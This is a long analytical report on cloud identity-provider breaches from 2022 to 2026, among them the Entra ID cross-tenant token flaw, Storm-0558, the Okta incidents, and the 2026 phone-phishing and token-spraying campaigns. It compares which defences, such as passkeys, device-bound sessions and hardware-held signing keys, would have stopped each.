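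An attacker posing as an ordinary user could have read most of what Entra ID held about an organization, including its staff, groups, login rules and applications, and the recovery keys for some encrypted laptops. An attacker posing as a Global Administrator could also have changed all of this information and created new accounts with full powers. Those accounts could then have been used to open the organization's email, files and Azure servers, and any outside application that relied on Entra ID for login.

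Mollema also thought the attack could have spread quickly, because guest accounts link so many tenants. He estimated that an attacker could have gathered, within minutes, the information needed to compromise most of the world's tenants. Microsoft's own tenant would probably have been among the first compromised, since its consultants are often guests in customers' tenants. This is an extrapolation, because he tested the individual steps only in tenants he was authorized to use and never tested how far the attack would spread.

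### Few traces and a fast fix

A victim would have had little chance of noticing an intruder who only read data. Microsoft did not log when Actor tokens were issued, and any such log would have been in the attacker's tenant. The old interface also gave customers no record of what anyone read through it. Changes usually appeared in the victim's audit log, but they were attributed to a legitimate administrator.

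Tampering left one trace, a log entry that combined the administrator's address with the name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange. Mollema published a search for this unusual combination, so organizations could look for past tampering, but they couldn't use it to find out whether data had been read.

Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, the day he found it, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide on July 17. On August 6 Microsoft added a further restriction that in effect let only its own internal services obtain Actor tokens for the old interface. Three days is very fast for fixing a service that hundreds of thousands of organizations depend on, and customers did not have to do anything.

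Microsoft was slower to tell customers. On September 4 it published the flaw as CVE-2025-55241, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The summary in the official record, reproduced by GCVE (2025), is only "Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability". The Stack called Microsoft's notice "bare-bones". Most customers could not learn that a stranger might have taken over their tenant until Mollema published his account on September 17. Biometric Update noted that the severity score later rose from 9.0 to the maximum of 10.

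Microsoft told Mollema that its telemetry showed no abuse of the flaw, and The Hacker News (2025) reported no sign of exploitation. This is the best evidence available, and an attacker who used the flaw widely might well have made changes that someone noticed. But only Microsoft can examine the telemetry, and Mollema did not say how long the flaw had existed or how far back the records went. In 2023, Microsoft had not kept its logs long enough to show how it lost a signing key.

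Practical 365 pointed out that the flaw had gone undetected throughout the Secure Future Initiative. The criticism is fair, since finding such weaknesses in old identity systems was a large part of the programme's purpose. Microsoft published a post that July about removing these insecure practices from its services, but it has not said how many services still use Actor tokens.

### What separates one tenant from another

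Storm-0558 and Mollema both exploited missing checks on tokens that carried a valid Microsoft signature. Business email did not check whether a consumer key could sign tokens for an employee's account, and Azure AD Graph did not check whether a token from one tenant was valid in another. In both cases, the missing check was a few lines of code comparing two identifiers, and the isolation that customers tend to expect of a tenant depended on it.

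The 2023 attack caused actual harm across tenants, because Storm-0558 used one key to open mailboxes at 22 organizations that had nothing in common except their email provider. The flaw Mollema found in 2025 harmed nobody, as far as anyone knows, but it would have let an attacker control the whole tenant, whereas Storm-0558 could read email. The 2025 attack would also have been easier to start, because Storm-0558 had to steal one of Microsoft's best-protected secrets before it could exploit the checking mistake.

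Microsoft's move to hardware modules that do not let a signing key out would probably have prevented the theft if a crash dump was to blame. It would have made no difference to the flaw Mollema found, because Microsoft had issued the token he used. Better token checks would have protected business customers in both cases. But they would not help if someone stole a key that Entra ID itself uses for business accounts, because tokens forged with that key would pass every check.

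Separate keys probably limited the damage that the missing check could have caused in 2025. Microsoft runs "national clouds" for certain governments and countries, and these have their own signing keys. Mollema had no access to these clouds, but thought it unlikely that a token from the public cloud would have worked there. An attacker who already had a tenant inside a national cloud could probably still have reached its other tenants.

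### Flaws disclosed in 2026

Microsoft disclosed at least five more critical flaws in Entra ID between January and September 2026. It fixed all five itself and marked none as exploited.

| Disclosed | Flaw | Severity | Type of fault | Did an attacker need an account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | CVE-2026-24305 | 9.8 | Not described | No |
| May | CVE-2026-42901 | 10.0 | Failure to verify where something came from | No |
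| August | CVE-2026-69836 | 10.0 | Unsafe handling of data, allowing an attacker to run code | No |
| September | CVE-2026-62916 | 9.1 | A way around authentication | No |
| September | CVE-2026-83941 | 9.9 | A missing permission check | Yes, an ordinary one |

The May flaw resembles the 2025 one most closely. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42901* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes it as an "origin validation error" that let an unauthorized attacker gain privileges. Accepting a token from the wrong tenant would fit that description, but so would other mistakes. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42901* (2026) lists its scope as "changed", meaning an attacker could do damage beyond the component containing the flaw. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-83941* (2026) lists the same scope for the missing permission check. Neither entry shows that an attacker could have crossed into another tenant.

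Microsoft initially reported in its bulletin that attackers were already exploiting the August flaw. It changed the exploitation status to "No" on August 21, after a reporter asked about it, according to The Hacker News (2026). An attacker who can run code inside an identity provider's service could in principle do more than one who can misuse a token, but Microsoft gave no details of what such code could have reached.

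Five critical flaws in nine months is a troubling number, although it partly reflects greater openness. The Board had complained that cloud companies often do not publish flaws they can fix without their customers' help. Microsoft now publishes them, and said it disclosed the August flaw for transparency. Another identity provider with no such entries may have had similar flaws and not published them. Still, a one-line description doesn't let a customer judge whether its tenant was ever at risk.

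Some serious flaws do not let an attacker cross between tenants. In April, the security company Silverfort disclosed one in Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's system for giving AI agents their own identities. ThaiCERT's *Vulnerability in Microsoft Entra Agent ID Could Lead to Privilege Escalation* (2026) explains that a role meant only for managing agents could also modify other applications' identities in the same tenant. An attacker who already had that role might have been able to take over the tenant, but could not use the role to enter other tenants.

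Attackers did exploit a flaw across many tenants later in the year. It was in Entra Connect Health, a supporting service that monitors the link between an organization's own login servers and Microsoft's cloud. The flaw, present in the service's interface from July 23, let outsiders read information about other organizations' tenants. *Microsoft Confirms Entra Connect Health Flaw Exposed Admin Emails and Tenant Data* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft discovered it on November 9 and fixed it on November 19.

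The attackers could see administrators' email addresses, tenant names, the type of Entra licence and whether an organization synchronized its own directory with the cloud. Microsoft said they could not obtain passwords, tokens or working keys. The flaw could also have let them change monitoring settings, but Microsoft found no sign that they had. The interface also returned an expired certificate for an internal service. Microsoft had shut down the service in late 2024 but had not removed the certificate from storage.

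Like Okta's list of support users, the stolen data can help attackers choose whom to phish. Netzwoche's *Angreifer lesen Konfigurationsdaten von Microsoft-Kunden aus* (2026) reported that Microsoft would not say who the attackers were, when they began or how many customers they had affected. The script Microsoft gave administrators shows only the current values of the kinds of information the flaw exposed, so they cannot use it to find out what the attackers read.

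## The 2026 phone-phishing campaigns against single sign-on accounts

In 2026, criminals broke into many companies by phoning employees, claiming to be from the IT department, and talking them through a login on a fake page. They then copied files from the applications that the login gave access to and threatened to publish them unless the companies paid. Security companies call the method voice phishing, or "vishing".

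Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) reported on January 30 that phone-phishing attacks on single sign-on accounts had increased significantly. Google, which owns Mandiant, was tracking several groups that used the same approach. Silent Push's *Special Alert* put the number of targeted organizations at more than 100, though not all of them were necessarily breached.

### One phone call, step by step

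Google's most detailed account of a call is by Larsen, McLellan and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to BlackFile*, and concerns a group that hired people to do the phoning. The caller usually rang an employee's personal mobile, which her company's security tools did not cover, and told her that she had to update her MFA settings or switch to a passkey. The attack then went as follows:

1. The caller sent her to a copy of her company's login page. Its web address began with the company's name and contained a word such as "passkey" or "enroll".
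2. She typed her username and password, and the attackers immediately entered them on the real login page.
3. The real page asked for a second factor. Believing this was part of the setup, she supplied the code or approved the prompt on her phone.
4. The attackers, now logged in as her, opened her security settings and registered an MFA device of their own.

A code from a text message or an authenticator app is not tied to the site where the employee types it, so an attacker who captures it on a fake page can enter it on the real site a few seconds later. Okta had already called such codes ineffective against VoidProxy, a phishing service active since at least January 2025 that relays logins in the same way. A passkey or hardware key would not have worked on the fake page.

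The fourth step lets the attackers return after the first session expires, because they can pass the next MFA check themselves if they still have a working password. The caller's story also gives the employee an innocent explanation for any alert about a new device. Mandiant advises companies to look for mailboxes with deleted security notifications, which suggests that some intruders don't rely on the story alone.

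The call itself leaves little evidence. Microsoft (2026) reported in September that if the employee opens the link on her own phone, her company may have no record of the fake page. Investigators sometimes have only her memory of the conversation to explain how the intrusion began.

### Why one employee's account is enough

An ordinary employee's account is enough for extortion, because it can open many files the victim would pay to keep private. The employee's single sign-on home page also helps the intruder find those files, because it lists every application she can use. By contrast, the intruders who used Okta's stolen support files in 2023 needed administrators' sessions because they wanted to change customers' login settings.

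Microsoft published a timeline of one such intrusion:

| Minutes after the first login attempt | What the intruder did |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | Passed the MFA check and logged in |
| 2 | Listed the applications assigned to the employee |
| 3–4 | Opened her account and security settings |
| 11–50 | Requested access to shared files and her mailbox |
| 14 | Logged in to a portal for internal applications and virtual desktops |
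| 16 | Logged in to Teams, Microsoft's search service and an internal business application |

These records show which services accepted the login, but Microsoft cautioned that they do not prove the intruder opened or downloaded any particular document. With one login, the intruder moved so quickly that a security team taking half an hour to react would have been too late to keep them out of any service in the table.

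Obsidian Security, which monitors business applications, saw a similar pattern after intruders phished an Okta account. The intruders quickly went through the applications linked to the account, apparently to find out what it could reach.

In one case Larsen and colleagues investigated, a script downloaded more than a million files from a victim's SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's file-storage services. The group also took data from Salesforce, which holds sales and customer records, and Zendesk, which holds support tickets. It searched for terms such as "confidential" and "SSN" (US Social Security number).

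When the intruders reused a stolen session cookie to fetch files directly, Microsoft 365 often logged these downloads as "FileAccessed" instead of "FileDownloaded". A company that set alerts only for "FileDownloaded" could miss the theft, much as Okta's investigators missed file downloads in 2023 because they searched for the wrong type of event.

An attacker who takes over an ordinary account is still limited by that account's permissions. In May, Microsoft (2026) described a group it calls Storm-2949 that tried to add its own credentials to an application's identity in the victim's tenant but failed because the accounts it had taken over did not have permission. The group then compromised three more users with the same methods and copied files from the victims' cloud storage.

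### No flaw in the login software

Mandiant said in January that the intrusions did not result from a vulnerability in any vendor's products or infrastructure, and Larsen and colleagues repeated this in May. Google has an interest in saying this about its own products, but not in protecting its competitors Okta and Microsoft. The sequence of events also supports the statement, since the login service received the right password and a valid second factor before it issued a genuine token to the attacker.

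The attackers therefore breached individual customers' accounts. They copied the login pages of companies that use Okta but did not breach Okta itself, though headlines about an "Okta vishing campaign" can suggest otherwise. ZeroFox's *Possible ShinyHunter SSO Phishing Campaign Identified* (2026) reported that the callers also targeted accounts hosted by Google and Microsoft.

### Who made the calls

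Google uses the label UNC, followed by a number, for a cluster of activity that it has not tied to a known group. The Hacker News (2026) listed three in January: UNC6661, UNC6671 and UNC6240 (Google's name for ShinyHunters).

UNC6661 made the phone calls in the January intrusions. According to ITPro's *Google issues warning over ShinyHunters-branded vishing campaigns*, its callers said the company was updating its MFA settings. UNC6240 then handled the extortion, according to Cybersecurity Help's *ShinyHunters SaaS breaches linked to Vishing and SSO phishing campaign*. ShinyHunters had worked with phone phishers before. In 2025, a cluster called UNC6040 targeted companies' Salesforce data, and Google lost business contact details to similar activity that June.

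UNC6671 carried out both the break-ins and the extortion itself, under the name BlackFile. It used the ShinyHunters name at least once to make a threat more credible. Larsen and colleagues still judged the two to be independent, because UNC6671 had separate negotiation channels, registered its domains differently and ran its own leak site. UNC6671 targeted dozens of organizations in North America, Australia and Britain. It typically demanded millions of dollars at first, but often dropped to low six figures once a victim negotiated. When victims didn't reply, it flooded staff with emails, left executives threatening voicemails and, in severe cases, made hoax emergency calls to send armed police to employees.

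BlackFile announced in May that it was shutting down "under this name". By August, Google had linked the same people, or others close to them, to four more names: Redact, Pink, Helix and Falcon (Mitchell, 2026, *Google links UNC6671 to cloud extortion brand shift*).

Okta and Microsoft track these groups under their own labels:

| Label | Company using it | What the company links it to |
|---|---|---|
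| UNC6661 | Google | Break-ins followed by ShinyHunters extortion |
| UNC6240 | Google | ShinyHunters extortion |
| UNC6671 | Google | BlackFile, then probably Redact, Pink, Helix and Falcon |
| O-UNC-066 | Okta | Pink |
| O-UNC-053 | Okta | ShinyHunters' leak site, then Inception |
| Storm-3121 | Microsoft | Break-ins leading to ShinyHunters and Falcon extortion |
| Storm-3032 | Microsoft | A BlackFile splinter group, now Helix |

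Google ties Falcon to the people behind BlackFile, while Microsoft ties it to a supplier of ShinyHunters. Both could be right if the same callers work for more than one extortionist. The security company Bridewell found one phishing kit running under naming patterns that other researchers had attributed to different groups. Bridewell also warned that its own attribution of an attack to ShinyHunters was based on shared tools and methods and did not identify one definite culprit.

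The FBI describes The Com, the loose network to which many of these criminals belong, as having thousands of mostly young members who form groups for a particular purpose and then split up. This also makes firm boundaries between groups unlikely. The evidence for a common method is therefore much stronger than the evidence for who used it in any one case.

### Victims, and what the extortionists claimed

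In January, ShinyHunters claimed responsibility for the calls and published what it said was data from Crunchbase, SoundCloud and Betterment, according to *ShinyHunters group opens new dark web leak site*, a DataBreaches.Net article. ZeroFox said that Crunchbase had reportedly confirmed a breach and that the other two had acknowledged incidents. Acknowledging an incident does not confirm how the intruders got in or how much they took.

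According to Bridewell, the healthcare company Abbott blamed ShinyHunters for its breach and said that the intruders had used a phone call and a compromised Entra single sign-on account.

The security company ReliaQuest confirmed in August that one of its employees had given a password to an attacker. ShinyHunters claimed to have gained much deeper access to the company, but ReliaQuest disputed this (Markovic, 2026, *ShinyHunters taunts ReliaQuest after its own employee falls for social engineering attack*). Both had a reason to distort the facts, since ReliaQuest sells security services and ShinyHunters wanted to be paid.

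Record counts deserve the most suspicion. Google's investigators reported the figure of a million files but did not name the victim. By contrast, a Telegram channel called SHINYCORP 2 advertised 335.9 million records that it said came from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The security company Cyble judged the channel to be an impostor relisting data from old breaches, according to ThreatRoundup's *Cyble Sorts the Real ShinyHunters From the Copycats* (2026).

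Cyble counted 161 entries on ShinyHunters' leak site between October 2025 and mid-October 2026. Of the 157 victims named there, 114 were in the United States. The site almost certainly also published data from intrusions that didn't involve phone phishing, so these figures are not a count of phone-phishing victims. They may also omit companies that paid to stay off the list.

### From ShinyHunters to Inception

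The group that Okta calls O-UNC-053 has been phoning employees since March 2026. Okta saw it register fake login domains for particular companies, and its victims appear on the ShinyHunters leak site one to 28 days later. According to Markovic (2026), in *ShinyHunters-linked crew resurfaces on new leak site*, this suggested a working relationship between O-UNC-053 and ShinyHunters, and perhaps a formal agreement.

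Police arrested alleged ShinyHunters affiliates and the leak site went offline, but accounts of the dates differ. Okta put the arrests on September 15 and 29, while Cyble reported that one member was in custody in Jordan by September 28 but not arrested until October 3. Okta said the site went offline in September, but Cyble found entries on it up to mid-October.

The calls continued after the arrests, and O-UNC-053 kept registering domains through October and early November. In late October it began using addresses that combined the target's name with "legal" or "legaldept". Another security company, Palo Alto Networks, had counted more than 70 legal-themed domains since October, each made for a particular target, according to The Hacker News' *Okta Links ShinyHunters-Associated Vishing Group to New INCEPTION Data Leak Site* (2026).

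The callers prepared carefully. Most of the fake pages copied the target's Okta login, but the one for the carmaker Lucid Motors copied another company's login product, so someone had checked which product Lucid used. The pages also redirected unintended visitors to the target's real login page, which made the fakes harder for researchers to recognize. None of the legal-themed domains was set up to handle email, which fits an attack by phone.

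On November 16, a new leak site called Inception began listing companies for which O-UNC-053 had registered domains six to 19 days earlier. Okta concluded that O-UNC-053 had very likely changed its affiliation, because its infrastructure and methods stayed the same while the leak site changed. Okta did not conclude that O-UNC-053 runs Inception. *Inception Extortion Gang Runs Vishing Campaign on SSO* (Reyes, 2026) reports that Inception denies the connection, but an extortion gang has good reason to deny a link to a group whose members are being arrested.

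Within days, Inception had named AMD, AutoZone, Cigna Healthcare, Henry Schein, Lucid Motors, Paychex and PepsiCo as victims. As of November 25, none of the seven had confirmed a breach, according to ThreatRoundup's *Inception Crew Phones Staff Onto Fake ‘Legal’ Okta Logins* (2026). The domain registrations show that someone intended to attack the companies Okta matched to the list, but not that an employee answered the phone and complied.

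ShinyHunters may be back as well. Cyble considers a leak site that appeared on November 23 to be genuine, partly because its operators hold the group's signing keys. But the keys alone would not establish who is running the site, because anyone who has them can sign with them, and Cyble also reported that police had been operating the jailed member's access.

### Passkeys as the pretext

Companies have been asking staff to adopt passkeys, and callers exploited this by offering to help. In the campaign that Microsoft had observed since May and described in September, callers told employees that their passkey, MFA or single sign-on settings needed an urgent update.

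The request to set up a passkey was often a pretext. Some employees landed on a fake page that relayed their login, as in the January attacks. Others fell for device code phishing, which Midnight Blizzard had used since 2024. In fewer cases, the attackers sent the passkey message over Teams from a colleague's account they had already taken over.

Two months earlier, Okta's *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* (Bordjiba, 2026) described a similar scheme, in which the Pink group had been using a kit aimed at Microsoft 365's passkey enrolment process since April. A company is especially exposed while it introduces passkeys, because employees expect unfamiliar instructions from IT and their old, weaker login methods may still work.

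Once inside, the attackers in Microsoft's cases generally took fewer than 1,000 files or emails an hour, probably to blend in with normal work. At 1,000 files an hour, copying the million files in Google's BlackFile case would have taken about six weeks. An alert for sudden bulk downloads would catch attackers like those in the BlackFile case more easily than those in Microsoft's cases.

On October 7, Okta published data on how often attackers use different kinds of account takeover. It concluded that hackers may be using AI more, but their top priority is still getting around identity controls, according to *AI underscores singular importance of phishing-resistant authentication, Okta says* (Geller, 2026). A second Okta report that day described attempts to bypass strong authentication. Okta sells phishing-resistant login, so it benefits if customers put identity first in their security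 budgets.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* similarly found that identity compromise underpinned 83% of compromises in the second half of 2025. That percentage can't show how common vishing is, because the category covers stolen tokens as well as phone calls. Google, like Okta, sells identity products, so it has a commercial interest in a high figure. The best evidence that codes are the weak point is Okta's finding that O-UNC-053's kit captures passwords and codes but has no way to get past passkeys or FastPass, Okta's own phishing-resistant login.

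### Stolen tokens and stolen application secrets

Other attackers reached many organizations in 2026 without a long phone call to each victim. Between July 14 and September 22, the security company Huntress saw one campaign compromise 97 Microsoft 365 accounts at 79 organizations, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft 365 Token-Replay Attacks Compromise 97 Accounts at 79 Organizations* (2026). At least 61 of those organizations therefore had only one account compromised.

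The attackers collected tokens from several sources, including fake pages that relayed logins and device-code phishing. They then tried the tokens on Microsoft's services from their own machines, often within minutes. Huntress called this "token spraying" because the attackers tried many tokens across many organizations, as password sprayers do with passwords. Huntress counted more than 200,000 failed login attempts and 497 successful ones.

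The attackers registered at least 48 fake computers in the victims' tenants. In at least 19 organizations, they removed the employee's MFA methods and added their own within three hours of first logging in. They hid incoming emails that mentioned payroll, deposits or bonuses, which suggests they wanted to redirect salaries.

Huntress found that a single device-code phishing operation registered 468 fake devices at 305 organizations in November. Resetting passwords did not remove the intruders, because their access came from the registered devices, so the organizations also had to delete those devices (ThreatRoundup, *Device-Code Phishers Plant 468 Rogue Devices in 305 Entra Tenants*, 2026).

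Another attacker used no employee's login at all. Managed service providers run IT systems for other companies, and their applications often have access to clients' tenants. The security company Todyl reported that a lone hacker had collected stolen secrets for such applications and was using them to log in to Entra ID. Jones (2026), in *Attacker abuses Microsoft Entra ID to target downstream MSP clients*, gives the numbers:

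| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| Application registrations targeted | 45, at about 18 organizations |
| Registrations that accepted the stolen secret | At least 33 |
| Organizations reached, including the providers' clients | 27 |
| Tenants searched | 25 |
| Material accessed | 81 files downloaded and about 2,300 mailbox items |

The hacker reached more organizations than he or she had targeted, probably because some applications had permissions in several tenants, like the one that let Midnight Blizzard into Microsoft's corporate tenant. The clients included energy companies and government bodies. Even a client with perfectly trained staff could have been exposed, because the stolen secret belonged to its provider's software.

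The hacker took little data from the 25 tenants and may have been sampling them to decide which were worth more attention. The attempts were still going on when Todyl published its findings.

### What criminal campaigns reveal about state attackers

State and criminal attackers use some of the same methods. Google found UNC6293, as well as Midnight Blizzard, using device code phishing against Microsoft 365 users. *Creative Phishing Attack on Prominent Academics and Critics of Russia* (Roncone and Shields, 2025) describes the targets, whose correspondence would interest a government far more than an extortionist.

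If hired callers with a shared phishing kit can get into large companies, an intelligence service can too, and it can spend longer studying whom to call. Mandiant warned help desks not to accept an employee's ID number, Social Security number or manager's name as proof of identity, because ShinyHunters already holds such data from earlier breaches.

We can infer very little about how many organizations state spies have breached from the number breached by criminals. Extortionists have to tell a company that they have its data, and often tell the public. Mandiant wrote that companies with inadequate logs often don't know about an intrusion until the extortion note arrives. A state spy who got in through the same kind of phone call would send no note, so the intrusion might never be counted.

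Criminals also stop early, once they have copied what one employee can open, because that is usually enough to demand a ransom. They have little reason to spend months working towards a company's most closely guarded systems. Storm-2949's failure to take over an application's identity shows that a permission check worked once, against a group that could still make money from the files it had. A state group that wanted source code or lasting access would have more reason to keep phoning employees until it reached one with the right permissions.

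## What the cases share and which defences would have stopped them

Since 2022, intruders and one researcher have found seven main ways to reach other systems through an identity provider or the trust placed in one. In the table, an organization counts as exposed if the intruder could have reached it, and as entered if there is evidence that the intruder did.

| Case | First foothold | Credential that took the intruder further | Organizations exposed | Organizations entered | Time to detection | Who noticed first | Who took most of the blame |
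|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okta, 2022 | A support contractor's network | An engineer's open session | 366 | 2 | 4 days | Okta | Sitel, the contractor |
| Okta, 2023 | A service account password, probably copied from an employee's Google profile | Administrators' session tokens | 134 | 5 | 1 day for a customer, 18 days for Okta | 1Password | An Okta employee, then Okta for its slowness |
| Cloudflare, 2023 | Credentials leaked through the Okta breach | A service token and service accounts | 1 | 1 | 9 days | Cloudflare | Cloudflare |
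| Midnight Blizzard, 2023–24 | A guessed password in a test tenant | An OAuth application | Microsoft and customers who had emailed it secrets | Microsoft and at least 1 customer | About 6 weeks | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Storm-0558, 2023 | Unknown | A consumer signing key | Essentially every Exchange Online customer | 22 | At least a month | The State Department | Microsoft |
| Entra ID flaw, 2025 | None needed | An internal token from the researcher's own tenant | Almost every Entra ID customer | None known | Unknown | Dirk-jan Mollema, a researcher | Microsoft |
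| Phone phishing, 2026 | A call to an employee | Her password and MFA code | More than 100 by January | No reliable total | Sometimes not until the ransom demand | Varies | The callers |

### Ordinary footholds, powerful credentials

The known footholds were weaknesses that many large companies have, such as an old network, a password saved in the wrong browser or a test account without MFA. Most of the damage came from the credential the intruder used next. In six of the seven cases, that credential worked without a person logging in, because it was an open session, belonged to software or could produce tokens directly. In the seventh, the phone phishers had to get through a normal login.

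The US standards agency NIST, in draft guidance written with CISA, similarly attributed recent token incidents to a combination of weak key protection, overly broad trust between systems and poor checks on tokens, according to Biometric Update. The guidance is voluntary. KPMG's *Cybersecurity* (2026) encourages companies to start reviewing how they check tokens and listing their signing keys before the guidance is final.

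Blame for a breach often falls on the person closest to the attacker's point of entry. Okta's post-mortem of its 2023 breach described an employee's lapse as the "most likely avenue", SecurityWeek reported. But that lapse exposed 134 customers only because Okta had a service account that could open their files with a password alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, by contrast, blamed Microsoft's security culture for the Storm-0558 intrusion.

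In most of these cases, intruders entered far fewer organizations than they could have, more because of their own choices than because of the defences. Storm-0558 kept its list of targets short to avoid notice, and Mollema reported the 2025 flaw instead of exploiting it. An attacker with the same access and less restraint could do much more harm, so the number of organizations exposed is a better guide to the worst case than the number entered.

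In five cases most of the blame fell on the provider or its contractor. The provider noticed the problem first in two of them (Okta in 2022, and Microsoft when Midnight Blizzard read its email), customers did in two others, and a researcher did in the fifth. Customers have an advantage in spotting misuse because they know what their own staff should be doing. A 1Password employee knew they had not requested a list of administrators, but Okta's systems had received the request from a valid administrator's session.

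Customers who noticed a breach first did not always find its cause. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, 1Password was assured that nobody had gained unauthorized access at Okta's end, and turned its attention to the employee who had uploaded the file.

Microsoft itself also discovered the 2026 flaw in Entra Connect Health, but three and a half months after it appeared. The sample is skewed, however, because the customers who noticed first were a security company and a government department with an experienced monitoring team, and intrusions that nobody noticed are missing.

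### Six defences against seven cases

"Yes" in this table means that the defence would have blocked a step the intruder needed.

| Defence | Okta 2022 | Okta 2023 | Cloudflare | Midnight Blizzard | Storm-0558 | Entra ID flaw | Phone phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions tied to a device or network | No | Probably | No | No | No | No | No |
| Short sessions and live revocation | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly |
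| Phishing-resistant login | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Mostly |
| Listing and replacing service credentials | No | Probably | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Limits on OAuth applications | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Signing keys in hardware | No | No | No | No | Probably | No | No |

None of the six defences would have stopped the 2022 intruder, who was remotely controlling an engineer's computer and using the engineer's session. Okta could have required anyone opening a customer's tenant to touch a hardware key plugged into the computer each time, which a remote intruder can't do. The 2025 flaw was a missing check in Microsoft's code, and only Microsoft could add it.

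### Tying a session to its device or network

A stolen session token is useful because applications usually accept it from any computer. A provider can make it less useful by ending the session when the connection changes. According to Okta's Secure Identity Commitment, a running list of security changes last updated in August 2026, Okta records which network operator an administrator connects through and ends the session if a later request comes from a different operator. For several administrative products, customers can also choose to end a session whenever the IP address changes.

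These rules would probably have stopped the break-ins at 1Password, BeyondTrust and Cloudflare. At BeyondTrust, the intruder used the token from an address in Malaysia and relied on API requests, which Okta's rule also covers. But a large network operator may serve millions of homes and offices. Midnight Blizzard already routes its traffic through ordinary users' connections and could pick one on a network the rules allow.

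Tying a session to the device is harder to get around. The browser creates a private key, ideally inside the computer's security chip, and must regularly prove that it has the key. A copied token soon stops working because the thief's computer cannot give that proof. Chrome's version is called Device Bound Session Credentials. Okta's support for Chrome's version was still in early access in August, although Okta's own device-bound single sign-on for Windows and macOS had reached general release.

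Neither method would have stopped the phone phishers. They logged in from their own computers, so the provider would have tied the sessions to those computers.

### Shorter sessions and faster revocation

A shorter session gives a thief less time to use a stolen token. Short sessions probably protected some of the 134 customers whose files the Okta intruder accessed. They would have protected BeyondTrust only if they lasted less than half an hour, because the intruder used its token within 30 minutes of the upload.

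With live revocation, the provider signals connected applications to close a user's sessions as soon as it learns of a problem. Microsoft's Continuous Access Evaluation works this way, and Okta has a similar feature called Universal Logout. This works only if the applications support the signals. Okta and more than 25 other organizations have been working through the OpenID Foundation on a common standard, IPSIE, that includes sharing these signals.

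Someone also has to notice the intrusion. In the phone-phishing case that Microsoft timed, a signal after 20 minutes would have come too late to keep the intruder out of Teams, but it could have interrupted a long download. If a group copies fewer than 1,000 files an hour, even a signal after several hours could save most of the data.

### Phishing-resistant login

Passkeys and hardware keys would have stopped most of the 2026 phone phishing because they don't work on a fake page. Any second factor would probably have kept Midnight Blizzard out of Microsoft's test account, since the group had only a guessed password. Many companies still lack a second factor, and Okta's 2025 study of logins to the resources it protects found that 70% of workforce users had adopted MFA of any kind.

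Companies need to require phishing-resistant login, not just offer it, because a caller can persuade an employee to use a code if the login page still accepts one. Brett Winterford, Okta's vice-president of threat intelligence, has described attackers trying to steer people away from FastPass, the company's phishing-resistant method. He advises companies to write the requirement into their login policies.

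Account recovery needs the same protection as sign-in. An attacker who cannot get past a hardware key may call the help desk and claim to have lost it. Okta lets customers apply phishing-resistant rules to recovery. It also uses an outside company, Persona, to verify the identities of Okta employees before unlocking their accounts or resetting their passwords.

Device code phishing works even when a company requires hardware keys, so companies have to block device code logins separately. Hardware keys also don't protect service accounts like those the intruder used against Cloudflare.

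### Service credentials and application permissions

Cloudflare would have prevented the November intrusion if it had replaced every credential that leaked in October. Companies find this difficult because service accounts often exist inside a single application, where the identity provider may not detect them. Okta's support system had such an account. Okta has since adopted a tool that finds these accounts in the applications it uses. It also says it has put "all feasible applications" behind its own single sign-on, but does not say how many it left out.

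Changing passwords frequently might have made the stolen Okta password useless before the intruder tried it, although nobody knows when it was stolen. Replacing signing keys on schedule would have disabled the key Storm-0558 used, but a newer key would still have worked if the group had stolen one instead.

An application keeps the same permissions when its secret is replaced. Microsoft's old test application had such broad permissions in the corporate tenant that an attacker who took it over could reach executives' mail. Tighter permissions would have stopped Midnight Blizzard even after the group guessed the password. Administrators can, for example, restrict a mail-archiving program to certain mailboxes and prevent ordinary users from approving new applications.

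Such limits would also have reduced the harm from the secrets stolen from managed service providers in 2026. They could not have eliminated it, because a company that manages its clients' accounts needs permission to change them. Clients can also restrict the network addresses from which an outside application may connect. Okta recommended this after incidents at Salesloft Drift and Gainsight, whose products connect to many customers' business applications.

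### Signing keys in hardware

A hardware security module signs tokens without releasing the key. It would probably have stopped Storm-0558 if the key leaked through a memory snapshot, but nobody has established that the key leaked that way.

An intruder who controls the provider's signing server can still use the hardware security module to sign forged tokens, but loses that ability once removed from the server. A copied key would keep working after that, until the provider replaced it.

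Customers also have to trust modules they can't inspect. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, points out that manufacturers almost never publish the modules' internal software, and that certification doesn't cover the code where real failures happen. It still describes certification as a useful starting point for questions to the manufacturer.

Microsoft is adding two protections in case someone does steal a key. One divides signing work among more keys, so that each has a narrower scope. The other, "stateful validation", keeps track of tokens instead of relying on the signature alone. Microsoft says this method can detect forged tokens. It would help in a case like Storm-0558, where the signatures were valid but Microsoft's identity system had never issued the tokens. It would be less useful against the 2025 flaw unless it also checked the tenant, because Microsoft had issued that token.

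### Logs that the customer holds

Logs helped expose several of the intruders, though they can't block one. The State Department found Storm-0558 with a log that most other victims lacked, and an IP address supplied by BeyondTrust led Okta to the compromised service account. A customer that keeps its own copy of the logs can also check a provider's account of events, as Cloudflare did in 2022 when it compared Okta's logs with its own email records.

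A customer can keep only what the provider records, however, and in the 2025 case there was no log of what anyone had read.

Microsoft now aims to retain its own security logs for at least two years, but two years would have been slightly too short for Storm-0558. The State Department raised the alarm in June 2023, so a two-year archive would have gone back to June 2021. The group was in Microsoft's network from April to August 2021. Investigators would have had records of the later months but not of the April crash that Microsoft once thought had exposed the key.

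### What Okta and Microsoft report

Many of the internal changes in Okta's Secure Identity Commitment address weaknesses from 2022 and 2023. The company has restricted what employees can do on their laptops, removed local administrator rights and required management software on every device that connects to its corporate systems. It has also introduced tools for handling incidents.

Okta says much less about results. It doesn't report how many customers have turned on the optional protections, or how many of its own service accounts it has found. It lists faster incident investigation under changes "launched since October 2024", but says it "will improve" the logging this requires. Slow log analysis was central to its failure in 2023, so it matters whether this work is finished. The document also lists webinars and charitable donations, which makes the security changes harder to assess.

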